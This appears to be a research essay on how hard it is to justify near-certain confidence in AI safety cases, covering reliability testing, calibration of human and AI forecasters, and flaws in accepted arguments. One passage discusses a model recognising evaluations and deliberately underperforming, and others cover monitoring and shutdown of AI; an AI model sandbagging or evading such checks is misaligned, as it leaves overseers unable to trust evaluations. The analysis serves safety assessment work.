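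Interventions also hide part of the evidence. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, nobody sees what would have happened without braking, so analysts have to simulate it, and the simulation may be wrong. Similarly, if a company takes its AI offline after an alarm, it may never find out whether the alarm was justified.

### Very rare failures

Testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is low enough. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

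Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which each bug removed from a program lowered its failure rate, and extended the trend. The program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 16 days. An AI shutdown is also rarely needed, but a realistic drill takes hours or days.

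Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from experience of use. If assessors start with no useful beliefs about a system and it then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a time t₀ without failing therefore has an even chance of running that long again. A 99.3% chance means odds of about 142 to 1, so t₀ has to be about 142 times t, the period being predicted. Predicting one year without failure at that confidence requires about 142 years without a failure. Adding copies doesn't change the ratio if the prediction has to cover all of them.

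Nearly two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but this made doubts about the test equipment and the oracle more important. They also objected to readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the evidence that developers can collect and what people know about similar systems.

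### Starting from confidence in the design

Regulators certify aircraft, and aircraft have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testing an aircraft adds to strong prior confidence that its software has few or no critical faults. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine this confidence with experience without requiring assessors to specify a complete set of prior beliefs.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give a simple version. The assessors supply one number, P, for the probability that the software has no relevant faults, in which case it never fails. If it does have faults, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. After t past demands without a failure, the probability of getting through s more is

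[ P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(t+s) ] / [ P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^t ]

The assessors then use the q that makes this result lowest. The worst q is somewhere in the middle, because software with a high q would probably have failed already and software with a tiny q will probably survive the future demands too. Whatever the true q is, the prediction can't be too optimistic, provided that P is right and future use resembles past use.

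With P at 90%, the worst-case prediction reaches about 99.3% once past use is five times as long as the period ahead. With P at 50%, past use has to be about 40 times as long, which is still much less than 142 times. With P at 99%, past use only has to be about a ninth as long as the period ahead.

The approach also lets developers extend their claims gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that nobody needs evidence on the first day that a new type of aircraft will fly safely for its entire lifetime. Regulators need only enough evidence for perhaps six months with a few planes, and those six months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. A staged release of an AI system could work the same way, though the people exposed to the early stages would bear the risk.

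When the prior evidence is weaker, cautious assessors need much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared assessors who treat all failure rates as equally likely with more cautious ones who commit only to the probabilities of a few broad ranges. To conclude that the software has a 99% chance of handling 46 further demands without a failure, the first group needs to see 4,602 failure-free demands, and the second needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges. With some choices of range, no number of successes is enough after a single failure.

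Frontier AI developers will find it hard to supply the prior confidence. Strigini and Povyakalo have in mind products simple enough that detailed analysis or proof might show they are free of faults. The switch that cuts off an AI's servers may be that simple, but a large neural network isn't, and neither is the group of people who decide whether to use the switch.

AI developers also change their systems often, which makes old experience less relevant. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies a self-driving car that moves to a new setting where the developers have reason to expect it to perform at least as well. In a numerical example with 200 successful scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises worst-case confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. With more old scenarios, confidence levels off at a value that depends on the assessors' prior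 beliefs.

### Which claims can be nearly certain

Claims that only report a measurement, such as an evaluation score, can easily exceed 99.3% certainty, because a second person can check for mistakes. That level is harder to reach when developers use such a claim to support one about something else. In another branch of the cyber case, Barrett and colleagues go from the claim that no new kind of attack has ever caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of detection to the claim that no AI-enabled attack will do so. Even if the first claim is beyond dispute, it only covers attacks made without AI.

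Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap with a story from the Second World War. Damaged American planes returned with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, so it seemed sensible to add armour to the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the data covered only planes that had survived. Most planes hit in the engines had not come back, so the engines needed the armour.

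Records of cyberattacks have a similar bias. A developer can list how quickly monitoring found each known attack, but the list omits attacks that nobody has found. Even a complete list would have to be very long, because monitoring must not miss a single new kind of attack. If ten new kinds appear while the AI is in use, and assessors start with the same even-handed prior as before, they would need about 1,400 earlier successes without a miss to be 99.3% confident that monitoring will catch all ten.

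The strength of the evidence that a model lacks some ability depends on how likely a low score would be if the model had it. A capable model might score badly because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, too little time or none of the tools that a real attacker would provide. Suppose a capable model has a 10% chance of scoring low for such reasons, while a model without the ability certainly would. A low score then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises an assessor's confidence in the claim from 50% to 91%. A low score from a second team that uses different methods, and has an independent 10% chance of missing the ability, would raise it to 99.0%. That is still short of 99.3%, and two teams that use similar methods will probably miss similar things.

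Confidence in the methods can change quickly. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer who reads a little-known but well-argued paper and comes to doubt a fine-tuning technique for bringing out hidden abilities. Every low score that relied on the technique would then be weaker evidence that a model lacks those abilities.

A model that can recognise a test poses a harder problem, because more testing of the same kind doesn't solve it. If there is a 5% chance that a capable model would recognise the evaluation and hold back throughout, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, whether the model fails 50 tasks or 50,000. Assessors who started at 50% could reach about 95% at most. The developers could state as a separate side-claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but that side-claim would need a probability of about 99.3%.

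Near certainty is still possible for a model that is clearly far below the dangerous level. Assessors who were already 90% confident, perhaps because a slightly weaker model had failed much easier tasks even with expert help, would reach 99.4% after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. They will find it harder to justify starting at 90% as models get closer to the dangerous level.

Claims about what people will do are the least promising. The shutdown claim depends on a forecast of how executives would behave, which ultimately rests on someone's judgement. A drill tests the equipment and the instructions, but managers who would hesitate in a real emergency have little reason to hesitate in a drill. If those managers would pass the drill 90% of the time, and managers who would act promptly would pass it 98% of the time, a successful drill raises an undecided assessor's confidence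 that the managers would act promptly from 50% to only 52%. Real shutdowns that cost the company money would be much better evidence, but even ten of those without a lapse would give only a 92% probability that the next one would also go without a lapse.

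## How reliable expert and AI judgements are near certainty

Tests can't settle some claims in a safety case, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable AI. Someone has to estimate how likely those claims are to be true. An expert can write 99.3% as easily as 80%, so the estimate is useful only if experts who write 99.3% are right about 99.3% of the time.

Psychologists use the term "calibration" for the match between confidence and accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events she rates at 70% happen, about 90% of those she rates at 90%, and so on. If only 75% of her 90% events happen, she is overconfident. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

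### People who are almost certain

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on how often people are wrong when they feel sure. In one experiment, people saw pairs of causes of death, said which kills more Americans, and gave the odds that their answer was right. Odds make it easier to express extreme confidence, because 1,000 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 look much further apart than 99.9% and 99.99%.

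Up to odds of about 3 to 1, people's confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Beyond that, their confidence kept rising but their accuracy hardly improved. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, when they should have been right 99% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. A probability of 99.3% means odds of about 142 to 1, close to the 100 to 1 odds at which they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

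To check whether people had simply misunderstood odds, the experimenters gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on odds and probability before testing them. The new group was still far too confident. In another version, the experimenters offered participants bets on the answers those participants had rated at 50 to 1 or better. Most accepted, although the bets would have lost them money.

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists later argued that experiments of this kind exaggerate overconfidence because the questions are unusually tricky. In their own experiments, overconfidence largely disappeared when the questions were a random sample from a topic. People tend to be most overconfident about hard questions and can be underconfident about easy ones. But attackers look for cases where defenders wrongly feel safe, so claims about security may have more in common with the tricky questions than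 with a random sample.

### Experts and trained forecasters

Professional expertise doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. In a typical question, officials estimated the chances that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true just 57% of the time.

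The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. A rating of 10% expresses as much certainty as a rating of 90%, but the statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 percentage points, compared with 33 for those rated at 90%. This is a problem for safety cases because their claims are nearly always positive ("the AI goes offline within one day"). One easy precaution would be to ask half of the assessors how likely the AI is to still be online after a day.

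These were quick survey answers, which Friedman treats as a measure of intuition. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence. Slower professional work can even be underconfident, as David Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who soon learn whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence.

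The largest body of evidence on trained forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which beat four rival teams in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people over three years. On average, the forecasters were overconfident by only 3%. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with online teamwork cut it to 1%.

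That average covers forecasts at every level of confidence, and Moore and colleagues found that the most confident ones were worse. According to Friedman, when the project's forecasters said 95%, the event happened closer to 85% of the time, so they were wrong about three times as often as they expected. If the same were true at 99.3%, the real figure would be 97.9%, and seven independent claims at that level would have an 86% chance of all being true, instead of 95%. But the real figure at 99.3% can't be inferred from a result for 95%, and could be higher or lower than 97.9%.

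Errors that would hardly matter at 60% matter a great deal here. The table shows the probability that seven independent claims are all true when an assessor has rated each of them at 99.3%:

| How often claims rated 99.3% are really true | Probability that all seven are true |
|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% |
| 98% | 87% |
| 97% | 81% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 90% | 48% |

If an assessor gives claims a 99.3% probability but only 97% of them are true, the assessor is off by 2.3 percentage points. When an argument depends on seven such claims, all independent, this error leads the decision-maker to believe there is about a 5% chance that at least one is false, when the real chance is about 19%.

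Assessors who know how overconfident they are can correct for it, but the correction lowers their stated probabilities. Someone whose 99.3% claims have come true 97% of the time should rate such claims at 97%. Her figures will then be calibrated, but the probability of the seven-part argument will fall from 95% to 81%, and she will need better evidence to raise it back.

### Why 99.3% is hard to check

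The arithmetic for software tests also applies to an assessor's track record. Suppose she has rated many past claims 99.3% likely to be true, and someone has since checked which were true. Showing with 95% confidence that her error rate is no higher than 0.7% takes 427 such judgements if all were correct, or 676 if one was wrong.

An assessor must be considerably more than 99.3% accurate to be likely to demonstrate 99.3% accuracy on this test. One who is wrong 0.7% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting 427 judgements in a row right, while one who is wrong once in 1,000 has about a 65% chance.

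Larger error rates are easier to rule out. A run of 99 correct judgements is enough to show, with the same confidence, that the error rate is below 3%. An assessor who is right 99.3% of the time has an even chance of achieving such a run.

The judgements also have to concern separate events, because many people forecasting the same election will be right or wrong together. The Good Judgment Project collected almost half a million forecasts, but they covered only 344 questions, fewer than the 427 outcomes the calculation requires. Most of those forecasts were presumably nowhere near 99.3%.

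Structured methods for eliciting expert opinion usually test the experts on far fewer questions. In the best-known method, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer perhaps ten questions from their own field whose answers the analysts already know. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The analysts then give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time and are narrow enough to be informative. Experts who do badly may get no weight.

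Asking an expert for ten 90% ranges is a good way to catch gross overconfidence. If only three of the ranges contain the truth, she is plainly not 90% reliable. But ten questions can't confirm that someone is almost always right. Someone who is right 97% of the time has a 74% chance of getting all ten right, and someone who is right 99.3% of the time has a 93% chance, so a perfect score barely distinguishes them.

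Tournament scores don't help much either. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster says 99.3% for events that really have a 97% chance, her average score on those events gets worse by

(0.993 − 0.97)² ≈ 0.0005

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models beat a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes by 0.024 to 0.033. Li and colleagues consider even this lead marginal in practice, yet it is around fifty times the penalty for the overconfident forecaster. That forecaster could do very well in a tournament without anyone noticing an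 error that turns 95% into 81%.

### A panel of simulated experts

Human experts also disagree with each other, and an outsider can't easily reproduce their estimates. Barrett and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by having a language model play the experts. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

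Barrett and colleagues used a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each instance played one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a futurist with a focus on technology. They set the model's randomness high to get varied answers. After each round, every instance received the individual answers and a statistical summary. The process ended once the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the instances whose answers had changed least from round to round.

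Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions had resolved, but they were published after December 1, 2023, and the model's training data ended that October. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than the Metaculus community's and had a better calibration score. The researchers add that the comparison was unfair to the panel, because the human forecasters could sometimes use more than six months of later news.

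This result is encouraging for forecasts in the middle of the range, but it provides very little evidence about reliability near certainty. Cautious forecasts can improve calibration without being more informative, as with the 30% chance of rain. Even if the panel had given 99.3% on all 100 questions and been right every time, that would only have ruled out an error rate of about 3% or more.

Averaging also makes extreme figures unlikely. If 49 panellists say 100% and one says 60%, the average is 99.2%. Researchers at the Good Judgment Project dealt with this by pushing averages towards 0% or 100%. They reasoned that forecasters who each know something different should be more confident together than separately. That reasoning fails for 50 instances of one model that have read the same question, because they all have the same information.

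Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the cyber safety case would turn out to be justified. They ran the whole process ten times and reported the mean and the standard deviation across the runs:

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut systems down | 67% ± 6 |
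| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have limited visibility of model enhancements | 62% ± 7 |
| Threat actors' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

Seven of the eight lie between 62% and 73%. That is a narrow range for such different worries, and it may mean that the panel found most of them vaguely plausible but couldn't distinguish much further between them. Ambiguous wording also makes the worries harder to judge. For example, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is almost certainly true if "may" means that it is possible, but has no clear probability if "may" means something stronger.

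As a warning, the estimates could still be useful. If a defeater would make a claim false, and the assessors want 99.3% confidence in that claim, the defeater can have a probability of at most 0.7%. It hardly matters then whether the panel's 67% for shutdown incentives should really be 50% or 80%. (Barrett and colleagues expect developers to mitigate or eliminate most of these defeaters before relying on such a case.)

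### Repeatable and accurate are different things

Barrett and colleagues present the small variation between runs as a benefit of the method. Another team using the same model and settings should get similar numbers, but those numbers could all be wrong by the same amount. A spread of four to seven points between runs is also small only for estimates near 70%. At 99.3%, it would make the figure meaningless because the entire doubt is only 0.7 points.

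The 50 simulated experts differ in their roles and in the random choices the model makes while writing. Averaging removes much of the random variation but not the errors that come from the model's training, which every instance shares. Telling an instance to play an economist doesn't teach it any new economics.

Even different models tend to go wrong on the same questions. On the later Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between the models' squared errors, compared with 0.42 on questions that resolved before 2025. Some of this correlation need not reflect shared flaws, since a surprising event increases every forecaster's error. But correlated errors limit how much a larger panel can improve accuracy. For example, if the errors themselves, rather than their squares, had a correlation of 0.62, averaging 50 forecasters would reduce random error no more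 than averaging 1.6 independent ones. The errors of fifty instances of a single model are probably even more correlated.

The panel's final forecast was more likely to be wrong when the simulated experts disagreed more, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053). A developer could therefore treat disagreement as a reason to investigate, but agreement is a much weaker reason for confidence.

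### AI forecasting in 2026

Models have improved a lot since that experiment. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best systems search for news and data, and some have models from different companies debate the answer.

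Metaculus also compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

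The same results show that adding forecasters doesn't always help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that teams of two and teams of ten performed about equally well, while much larger teams, which included weaker bots, did worse. For a safety case, a few strong and varied forecasters would probably be better than 50 copies of a weak one.

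In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar announcement about another benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. (Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.) The institute notes that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans had worked largely alone and had barely updated their forecasts. It also pointed out that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with market prices it had seen. A system that copies a good market can score well, but no market exists for most claims in a safety case.

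AI systems can now match excellent human forecasters on many questions and are much cheaper to consult, but this doesn't establish that either group is reliable at 99.3% confidence. The summer comparison measured average performance across all kinds of forecasts, and the human record near certainty isn't good enough that matching it would prove AI systems reliable.

The evidence on highly confident AI forecasts is less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. The prompt included an instruction to be calibrated and an explanation of what that meant. For forecasts made with more than 90% confidence, error rates still ranged from 15% to 32% across the models. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best overall calibration, was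 wrong 21% of the time at that level.

These models date from late 2025 and were given only the question and its description, so the best systems of 2026 may do much better. Nel's top category also runs from 90% to 100%, so it groups a forecast of 92% with one of 99.3%. Measuring the upper end of that range separately would take far more than 300 questions, because only a fraction would receive such confident forecasts.

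Before the US central bank's meeting in September 2025, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and an AI system's dipped below 90%. The bank did cut rates, and the superforecasters deserve credit for their forecast, but one correct forecast is only weak evidence that 100% was a better estimate than 92%.

### From tournament questions to safety claims

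Tournament organisers choose questions that will soon have a clear answer. In spring 2026, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. By contrast, the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day could be false for years without anyone finding out. Assessors who make such claims get little of the feedback that keeps weather forecasters calibrated.

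Skill in one area may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues found that accuracy varied far more between topics than between versions of Claude, and that different models did best on different topics. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a Brier score of 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics, though the geopolitics score is based on only 34 questions. In Barrett and colleagues' trial, many of the largest disagreements between the panel and the Metaculus community concerned political or organisational developments that depended on strategic decisions. The shutdown claim is also about a strategic decision.

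Training is more promising. Moore and colleagues describe older laboratory studies in which its benefits faded with time and didn't extend far beyond the original task, but their own training worked for a year on questions from many fields. However, overconfidence seems to extend across subjects at least as widely as the benefits of training. Friedman found it in all nineteen groups of officials and across virtually every subject, on questions about both the present and the future.

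Incentives also differ, because a tournament forecaster does best by being accurate, while a developer's staff may want the product to launch. Barrett and colleagues consider writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning and recommend that outsiders look for flaws in it. The same concern applies to probability estimates, since someone with an excellent record on Metaculus could still become overconfident after a few months on the team whose work she is assessing.

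Developers could build a more relevant record by asking assessors to predict small events in the safety process whose outcomes will become known. For example, assessors could predict whether the next unannounced drill will take the AI offline within a day, whether staff will finish the next update of the safety case within five days, or whether outside researchers will report an attack before June that monitoring missed. If several companies pooled such questions, they might eventually collect 427 judgements at 99.3%. The questions would have to be about as hard as the claims in the safety case, since anyone can build a perfect record by predicting obvious outcomes. A record made up mostly of drills and updates would also not show how well the same assessors can predict what executives will do in a real emergency.

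## What follows if the argument itself may be wrong

Assessors could give well-calibrated numbers to all seven parts of the seven-day example and still have far too much confidence in the safety case. Suppose an attacker uses the AI to write malicious software and keeps a copy. Taking the AI offline within seven days won't stop him from using that software. If the developers never thought of this, it doesn't lower the calculated confidence, because propagation combines only the doubts written into the argument. Adding a side-claim that nothing is missing lets the calculation include other doubts, but somebody still has to estimate how likely it is that everyone overlooked something.

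### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem for disasters that could kill billions of people. If a report puts the probability of such a disaster at one in a billion, that is the probability on the supposition that the report's own argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

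P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The probability that the report is seriously flawed and disaster occurs is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

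Nobody can know the two extra probabilities accurately, but Ord and colleagues think crude guesses are enough to change how people should read such reports. They apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the one-in-a-billion figure, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million.

Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, since the argument may have overstated the danger. But when an estimate is as low as one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. For moderate estimates the correction hardly matters, and might change 10% to 10.001%.

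The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of an unnoticed mistake in the physics is dozens of powers of ten larger, so changing the figure from 10^-40 to 10^-20 would make no practical difference.

### How often careful arguments are flawed

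Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to estimate the chance of a flaw. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues had found about six retractions per 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a minimum for serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when the error is important and easy to see.

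Ord and colleagues also estimated how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1% to 2% of the time. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, but probably aren't many orders of magnitude more reliable, so Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

None of these figures comes from safety cases. Journals also retract papers for misconduct, and a flawed paper may still reach a true conclusion. But a safety case with a hundred claims has more places for a mistake than most papers, and its writers usually want a particular answer. A range of 0.1% to 1% is therefore a rough starting point and could easily be too low.

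Ord and colleagues also break the soundness of an argument into three parts. The background theory has to be adequate, the model has to apply it adequately to the case, and the calculations have to be correct:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations)

This helps reviewers look for mistakes, but the parts still need numbers.

### Accepted arguments that were wrong

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started running at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that the particle accelerator might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential analysis used the rate of natural collisions between cosmic rays, and the survival of the stars, to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance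 of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. Survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, anyone around to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so in this case the conclusion held up despite the flaw.

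In 1954 American physicists made a serious modelling mistake, even though they were working in a hard science and knew the stakes were high. They expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicists understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

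A safety analysis can also describe a different system from the one that is built, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within 132 days in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer on the tail. According to The Asterisk's *The MCAS safety analysis*, the analysis that Boeing submitted to the American regulator described software that could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. On the planes that crashed, it could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, do so repeatedly and activate at low speed. A probability calculated correctly for the software in the document would therefore have been wrong for those planes.

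Pilots are a last defence when software goes wrong, but a case study by the University of Michigan's Ford School describes how Boeing avoided changes to the 737 that would have required costly simulator training, so that airlines could adopt the new model cheaply. The weaknesses in the safety assessment were not a complete surprise either. Rose (2024) says in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* that government agencies, academics and standards writers knew before the accidents that airliners could have severe design flaws.

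AI developers could easily make Boeing's mistake, since they often change a model or the tools around it after testing. A safety case would then need a claim that the released system is the same as the tested one in every way that matters.

A few famous failures aren't enough to estimate how often accepted arguments are wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) recommend studying the history of each kind of system. One source is airworthiness directives, the orders that regulators issue when someone finds a dangerous flaw in an approved aircraft. Frontier AI has no comparable history yet.

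### A ceiling on confidence

The formula that Ord and colleagues use for disasters works for confidence too. Let f be the chance that a safety case has a flaw nobody has noticed, and suppose that the conclusion of a flawed case is true half the time. Then

overall confidence = (1 − f) × calculated confidence + f × 0.5

Even if every probability assigned in the argument were 100%, overall confidence couldn't exceed 1 − f/2. The last column below gives the probability, calculated with the sum-of-doubts rule, that each of the seven parts would need for overall confidence to reach 95%.

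| Chance of an unnoticed flaw | Highest possible confidence | Needed in each of seven parts for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 99.29% |
| 0.1% | 99.95% | 99.29% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 99.35% |
| 2% | 99% | 99.42% |
| 5% | 97.5% | 99.62% |
| 10% | 95% | 100% |

If safety cases contain flaws about as often as the retraction model suggests papers do, the effect on a 95% target is negligible, but the effect on stricter targets is much larger. A safety case cannot support a 99.9% conclusion once the chance of a flaw exceeds 0.2%, however good the evidence for the leaf claims.

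The assumption that flawed cases are wrong half the time matters as much as the flaw rate. If only one flawed case in ten had a false conclusion, a 10% chance of a flaw would still allow 99% confidence. The strange-matter argument is one reason for optimism. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini also think that safety claims that turn out to be wrong are usually not dangerously wrong. If assessors have already lowered their confidence in a completeness side-claim to 98% because they might have missed something, they shouldn't count that doubt again here.

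### What 95% confidence guarantees

Doubt about an argument also limits how far assessors can rely on a claimed failure rate. If they are 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the remaining 5% doubt includes the possibility that it fails every time.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, turned this into a general bound. Let y be the claimed limit on the failure probability and x the doubt about the claim. In the worst case, the failure probability is y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The probability of failure on the next use is therefore at most

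(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With a doubt of 5% and a limit of one in 10,000, this gives

0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005 = 0.050095

With 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, we can guarantee only that the next use has at most about a 5% chance of failure. Tightening the claim to less than once in a billion uses, with the same confidence, barely lowers that bound.

The researchers had a real decision in mind. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would do, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that if people were reasonably confident in one in 10,000, they could safely treat one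 in 1,000 as true. By the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. (Later testing supported the one in 1,000 directly, with high confidence.)

The 5% is the chance that the claim is false, and whether it is false doesn't change from one use to the next. In the worst case, a false claim means the system fails on its first use. The chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is therefore at most about 6%, rather than the 99% we would get by treating each use as an independent 5% risk.

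The bound is also very pessimistic, because few systems that reach a safety review fail every time. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, had already derived the same bound and tried a smoother distribution of beliefs, in which moderately bad systems are much more likely than those that almost always fail. In their example, an assessor thinks a failure probability of 0.3% most likely and is about 67% confident that it is below 1%. The chance of failure on the next use, averaged over all the failure probabilities she considers possible, is 1%, compared with a worst-case bound of 34% for the same confidence.

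Successful use quickly rules out very unreliable systems. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues started with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses, and calculated an upper bound on the chance that the next use fails. The bound is 5.05% at first, 1.3% after one success, 0.23% after ten and 0.07% after a hundred. These figures assume that the uses are typical and that someone would notice every failure. The second assumption is doubtful for AI misuse, where an attack may stay hidden for weeks, so a first month without detected attacks may be weak evidence of safety.

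### Fallback arguments

Developers can also lower the bound before anyone uses the system, by showing that things won't be too bad even if their main argument is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini write p_L for the confidence in the main claim, q_L for its limit on the probability of an accident and q_H for the limit that holds even if the main claim is false. The probability of an accident on the next use is then at most

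p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

Suppose there is 95% confidence in the limit of one in 10,000, as before, and a fallback argument shows that the chance of harm is at most 1% even if the main argument fails. The bound becomes

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

or about 0.06%, instead of 5%. Without the fallback, the developers would need 99.95% confidence in the main claim to get the same result. A modest second claim can therefore replace near certainty about the first.

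*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example with airliners. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in a hundred. A passenger who knows only that her plane is a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight. Almost all of that risk comes from the bad models, so making the good ones even safer would barely reduce it.

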